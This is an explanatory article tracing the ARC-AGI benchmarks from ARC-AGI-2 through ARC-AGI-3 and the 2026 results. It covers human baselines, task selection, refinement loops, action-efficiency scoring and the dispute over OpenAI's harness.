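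ARC Prize's wording about program synthesis in o3 had become more definite since December. The launch post described o3 as a language model combined with "reasoning synthesis engines", and its score table listed o3's method as "CoT + Search/Synthesis" (CoT stands for chain of thought). OpenAI had published nothing in between to confirm Chollet's guess. A month later, in its analysis of the released o3, ARC Prize again called such explanations speculative. Knoop and Chollet had a stake in the question by then, having founded Ndea, a laboratory for guided program synthesis, in January.

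### Why ARC-AGI-1 needed replacing

The organisers began work on a successor in late 2021, three years before o3. The technical report by Chollet and colleagues lists several faults in the original besides its vulnerability to brute-force search. The organisers had leaked information about the private tasks by reporting an estimated 10,000 scores. The public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, so scores on the two sets were hard to compare. Very able people could solve more than 97% of the puzzles without much effort, so the test could not measure reasoning at their level.

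ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids, the demonstration pairs and the two attempts. It has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, matched for difficulty, and 1,000 public training tasks. The organisers removed from the evaluation sets every task that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved. Entrants now saw only their semi-private scores during the contest, and had to publish their code before they learned their private scores.

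The puzzles themselves demand more steps. In the red-and-blue puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, a solver who spots the one rule is nearly finished. The new tasks combine rules in four ways:

- Several rules apply at once. In one task the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape.
- Each step depends on the one before. Another task has a chain of objects in which the position of each one fixes the position of the next.
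- The context changes the rule. Shapes stack up at the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of their outlines.
- A symbol gets its meaning inside the puzzle. Small rectangles with holes in them form a key, and the solver must colour each larger shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes.

Reasoning models did especially poorly on the last kind. ARC Prize reported that the models tried mirroring and checked for symmetry, but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything else. They could consistently find a rule when a puzzle had only one rule or very few.

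### How people were tested

To get a firmer human baseline than ARC-AGI-1 had, the organisers tested 407 members of the public in person, mostly in San Diego, in 90-minute sessions. Each person received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for every task solved. They made 13,405 attempts at individual test inputs and got 62% right, typically taking a little over two minutes. Their professions and experience of programming, mathematics or puzzles made no clear difference to their results.

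ARC Prize kept an evaluation task only if at least two people had solved it in two attempts or fewer. The launch post's 100% score for a human panel follows from this rule and does not describe any individual. The average tester scored 60%, well below the 85% that a program needed for the grand prize.

The average is biased in the other direction. The organisers counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a task for more than five seconds, so a person who glanced at a puzzle and skipped it counted as failing. A patient solver would probably do better than 60%.

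These were the main scores at the launch:

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tester | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
| o3, December version, 6 samples | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| o1 pro | about 50% | 1% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| o3-mini, high effort | 35% | 0% | $0.41 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0% | $0.29 |

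The released o3 did no better a month later, scoring 2.9% at medium effort. According to the report, scores under 5% are mostly noise, so the order of the systems in this table means little. ARC-AGI-2 was meant partly to distinguish between systems more finely than ARC-AGI-1, but at first it did so less well. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-mini scored more than three times as high as GPT-4.5, but both scored zero on ARC-AGI-2, so those scores can't show whether reasoning models had improved on pretraining.

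### Choosing tasks that models fail

According to the podcast's description of the episode, the new tasks were "adversarially selected so that frontier reasoning models can't solve them". An obvious objection is that if test designers discard the puzzles that current models can solve, those models' near-zero scores are a product of the selection. Discarding the puzzles that too few people solved also raises the human score, so the gap between people and machines looks larger than it would on an unselected set.

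How far the organisers did this is uncertain. The selection procedure in the technical report has no step that removes a task because a reasoning model solved it, but the organisers did study where reasoning models failed and write new tasks accordingly. The estimate for o3 also suggests strong selection of some kind. ARC Prize based it on the tasks carried over from ARC-AGI-1, where o3 had solved at least three-quarters of the puzzles. If o3 would solve only 4% of the carried-over tasks, they must have come mainly from the minority it had failed.

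The organisers reply that they are looking for this gap. In a January foreword on the website of ARC Prize (2025), Knoop and Chollet said they wanted to inspire progress by drawing attention to basic things that people could do and AI could not. Chollet had written in December that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that definition, a single set of such tasks shows that AGI has not arrived, however hard they were to find.

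This reply is a good answer to the question of whether such tasks exist, but the fall from 75.7% to 4% does not show how far o3 was from human ability in general. The reply also assumes that the tasks are easy for people, but the average tester failed 40% of them.

Models released after the tasks were selected are a fairer test. The organisers had fixed the tasks by March, so they could not have chosen them to defeat the o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI released in April. Both still scored under 3% at low and medium effort. They were closely related to the models the organisers had studied, but the weakness was evidently not limited to one version.

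## From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3, April 2025 to December 2026

The 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 drew 1,455 teams, about as many as the year before, and again nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. The winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company NVIDIA, scored 24.03% on the private tasks at $0.20 per task. NVIDIA reported that they had fine-tuned a model with only 4 billion parameters. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the pair built on the ARChitects' 2024 system, keeping its test-time training and adding a large amount of computer-generated training data.

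Commercial models were more accurate by then, but they cost far more to run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on the semi-private tasks at $2.20 each. A system that the start-up Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 per task.

### Knoop's analysis of December 2025

In December, ARC Prize (2025) published a review of the year, evidently written by Knoop, since the writer thanks Chollet for launching ARC Prize and Ndea "with me". He now ranked reasoning models alongside the invention of language models. He had rated them much lower in October 2024, when he thought o1 had only gone from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning. He credited the new systems with some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but still thought AGI needed new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning.

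Knoop called refinement loops the central theme of the year. In a refinement loop, a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback on its mistakes. On the red-and-blue puzzle, a loop might run like this:

1. A language model proposes several rules, written as Python programs or in plain English.
2. The system applies each rule to the demonstrations and compares the results with the correct outputs.
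3. It returns the errors to the model. "Move red three cells to the right" fits the first demonstration, but puts red in the wrong place in the second.
4. The model proposes "move red towards blue until they touch", and the system checks again.
5. Once a rule gets every demonstration right, the system applies it to the test input.

Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Greenblatt's June 2024 method already included a short loop of this kind.

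Knoop used the term broadly. He applied it to long chains of thought in which a model catches its own errors, and to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a 7-million-parameter network that revises its draft answer up to 16 times. That model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues also included test-time training. But ordinary neural network training is also a series of small corrections in response to feedback, so such a broad term explains little about why scores rose in 2025 specifically.

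He argued that existing reasoning systems could reliably automate a kind of task, with "no new science needed", if the underlying model knew enough about the subject and something could check the answers. Competition mathematics and programming met both conditions. He found it strange that the systems needed knowledge of the subject, because he thought human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. This overstates the difference, since people also have to study mathematics to win an olympiad, though they probably need much less exposure to a subject before they can reason about it.

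Knoop suspected that the same dependence was inflating ARC scores. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. Evidently its training had included a lot of ARC material. Keeping the test tasks secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but if the secret tasks resemble the public ones, a model trained heavily on the public ones has an advantage. Knoop could not tell how large the advantage was, or whether the companies had sought it.

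He concluded that AI could reach the 85% target on the first two benchmarks with engineering alone, but that doing so efficiently still required "science and ideas". He also described machines that adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovations as "well within the realm of science fiction".

### ARC-AGI-2 nears its ceiling

Knoop was right about accuracy. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. The average person in the organisers' tests had scored 60%. The models' scores fit Knoop's prediction that companies would move refinement loops inside their own products, but they do not show how the models work.

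His remark about efficiency held up less well. The 2026 offline contest kept a tight limit on computing, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the 4 December results, reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. A year earlier, the best verified system had needed about $30 per task to reach 54% on the semi-private tasks, which the organisers had matched in difficulty to the private ones.

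Chen may have had the kind of new idea Knoop was asking for. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which Knoop and Chollet had both recommended, though better downloadable models may also have helped. Very small systems also improved. A network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for short programs that compress the demonstrations, and it scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks with 30 seconds of CPU time per task. When they combined it with NVIDIA's 2025 entry, the two scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

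The organisers had already announced that 2026 would be the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Chen won roughly $450,000 across the score and paper prizes.

### Games without instructions

Knoop wrote in December 2025 that ARC-AGI-3, then nearly ready, would probably require new ideas. ARC Prize released it in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with simple video games that have several levels and no stated rules or goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, chooses an action, and sees what changes. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

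Tim Scarfe discussed the benchmark with a team from Tufa Labs in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026). They showed him Locksmith, a public game in which the player has to reach the exit of a maze with two objects aligned. One of them had shown the game to a person who recognized the goal immediately and finished the first level within three seconds. AI agents often decided that the goal was to run down the energy bar, or to step ten times in the same area. The team's own system sometimes worked out the goal but stopped one move short because the last move, which a person would have tried, seemed to lead outside the maze.

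An earlier preview contest had shown why the organisers needed to score efficiency. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs won it with a program that tried huge numbers of actions and learned to prefer those that changed the picture. The program completed 18 levels without representing a goal, and Smit said he built it purely to maximise his score. The organisers then made the games harder and started penalising wasted actions.

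### How the scoring works

For each level that the agent completes, ARC Prize compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline:

*level score = (baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%*

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, calls this measure relative human action efficiency. An action is anything that affects the game, including exploratory moves and restarts. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes.

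Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that spends 15 actions learning what the controls do and 25 reaching the goal has used 40, so it scores (20 ÷ 40)², or 25%. If it had used 200 actions, it would have scored 1%. An agent that finished in 16 would score 156% by the formula, but the cap reduces this to 115%. An agent that fails to complete the level scores nothing.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent for these games, notes that later levels carry more weight. If three levels had weights of 1, 2 and 3, an agent that matched the baseline on the first two and failed the third would score 50%. The final score is the average over all the games. An agent that finished every level but took twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25%, so the final score is not the share of games solved.

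The baseline was originally the second-best human result on each level, and the cap was 100%. ARC Prize later switched to the median human result and raised the cap. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the median person 16, an agent that took 20 would have scored 25% under the old rule and 64% under the new one. Later scores are therefore somewhat inflated relative to the earliest ones.

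The median covers only people who completed the level, and many did not. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten testers for a game called vc33, of whom six finished all seven levels and one finished none. A score of 100% therefore means playing as efficiently as a typical person who completed the level, which is much better than the average tester did. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

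### From under 1% to 100%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and it requires the model to write down any information it will need later. The provider adapter uses the company's own memory features.

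| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at the launch | March | below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

These are scores on the semi-private games. The standard scores from October onwards come from Faisal's report. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the harness for Claude's 97.7%, but it must be the adapter, since the standard score is 81.2%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapter.

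In the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for a perfect score went unclaimed.

### The dispute over the harness

The argument began with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its developers were puzzled that it could hardly play simple puzzle games. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders gave their explanation in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

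Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. They let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the conversation so far. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses these settings in its products and trains its models to work with them, so Bigio and Sanders recommended comparing models using tests that include them.

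In the September post, ARC Prize said it was keeping the standard harness because a common interface makes comparisons between companies fair and provides all the information needed to solve each game. The organisers also believed that "a future AGI" should manage with notes of its own choosing. But they accepted that it was legitimate to ask how well a model does with its own memory features, and promised to publish both scores from then on.

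Both sides have a point. The adapter contains no hints about any game, and people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so erasing a model's reasoning after each move is an odd way to compare it with people. But the standard harness exposed a real weakness. Astra could evidently learn the games but often failed to write down what it would need later. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none".

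The adapter was also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. The cheaper run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that its own launch story had done this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from Sol's 7.8% two months earlier. The harness therefore explains a large part of the headline figure, but the model had also improved greatly.

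Astra's efficiency surprised the organisers, who had expected that even an AI system that could solve the games would need many more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks that the best models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people. Astra kept notes on where objects were and which controls moved them, in a compact notation it invented as it played. When the organisers let it run code, in a third harness called PRO-LONG, it wrote separate programs for navigating a maze, fighting guards and predicting patrols.

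### From puzzles to invention

The September post, which Knoop and Chollet reviewed before publication, called Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization, but said it was not AGI. The organisers pointed out that, unlike the real world, the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. In the July episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, Scarfe asked whether a system could do very well on ARC-AGI-3 without being any closer to AGI, and a member of the Tufa Labs team said yes.

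ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not only the application of known ones. The organisers' position has changed since 2024, when Knoop said that language models could not handle unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize now says that the models can learn an unfamiliar game but may not be able to invent.

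The mathematics of 2026 makes even that line hard to draw. The organisers cited OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, and the proof Levent Alpöge produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They took these results as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, using the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. This fits Knoop's two conditions, because mathematics has a huge literature and a computer can check a proof. But people would ordinarily call a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for over 160 years an invention, even if it came from a search. The proofs don't show whether AI can choose a worthwhile problem or devise a new field, since people had posed both problems long before.
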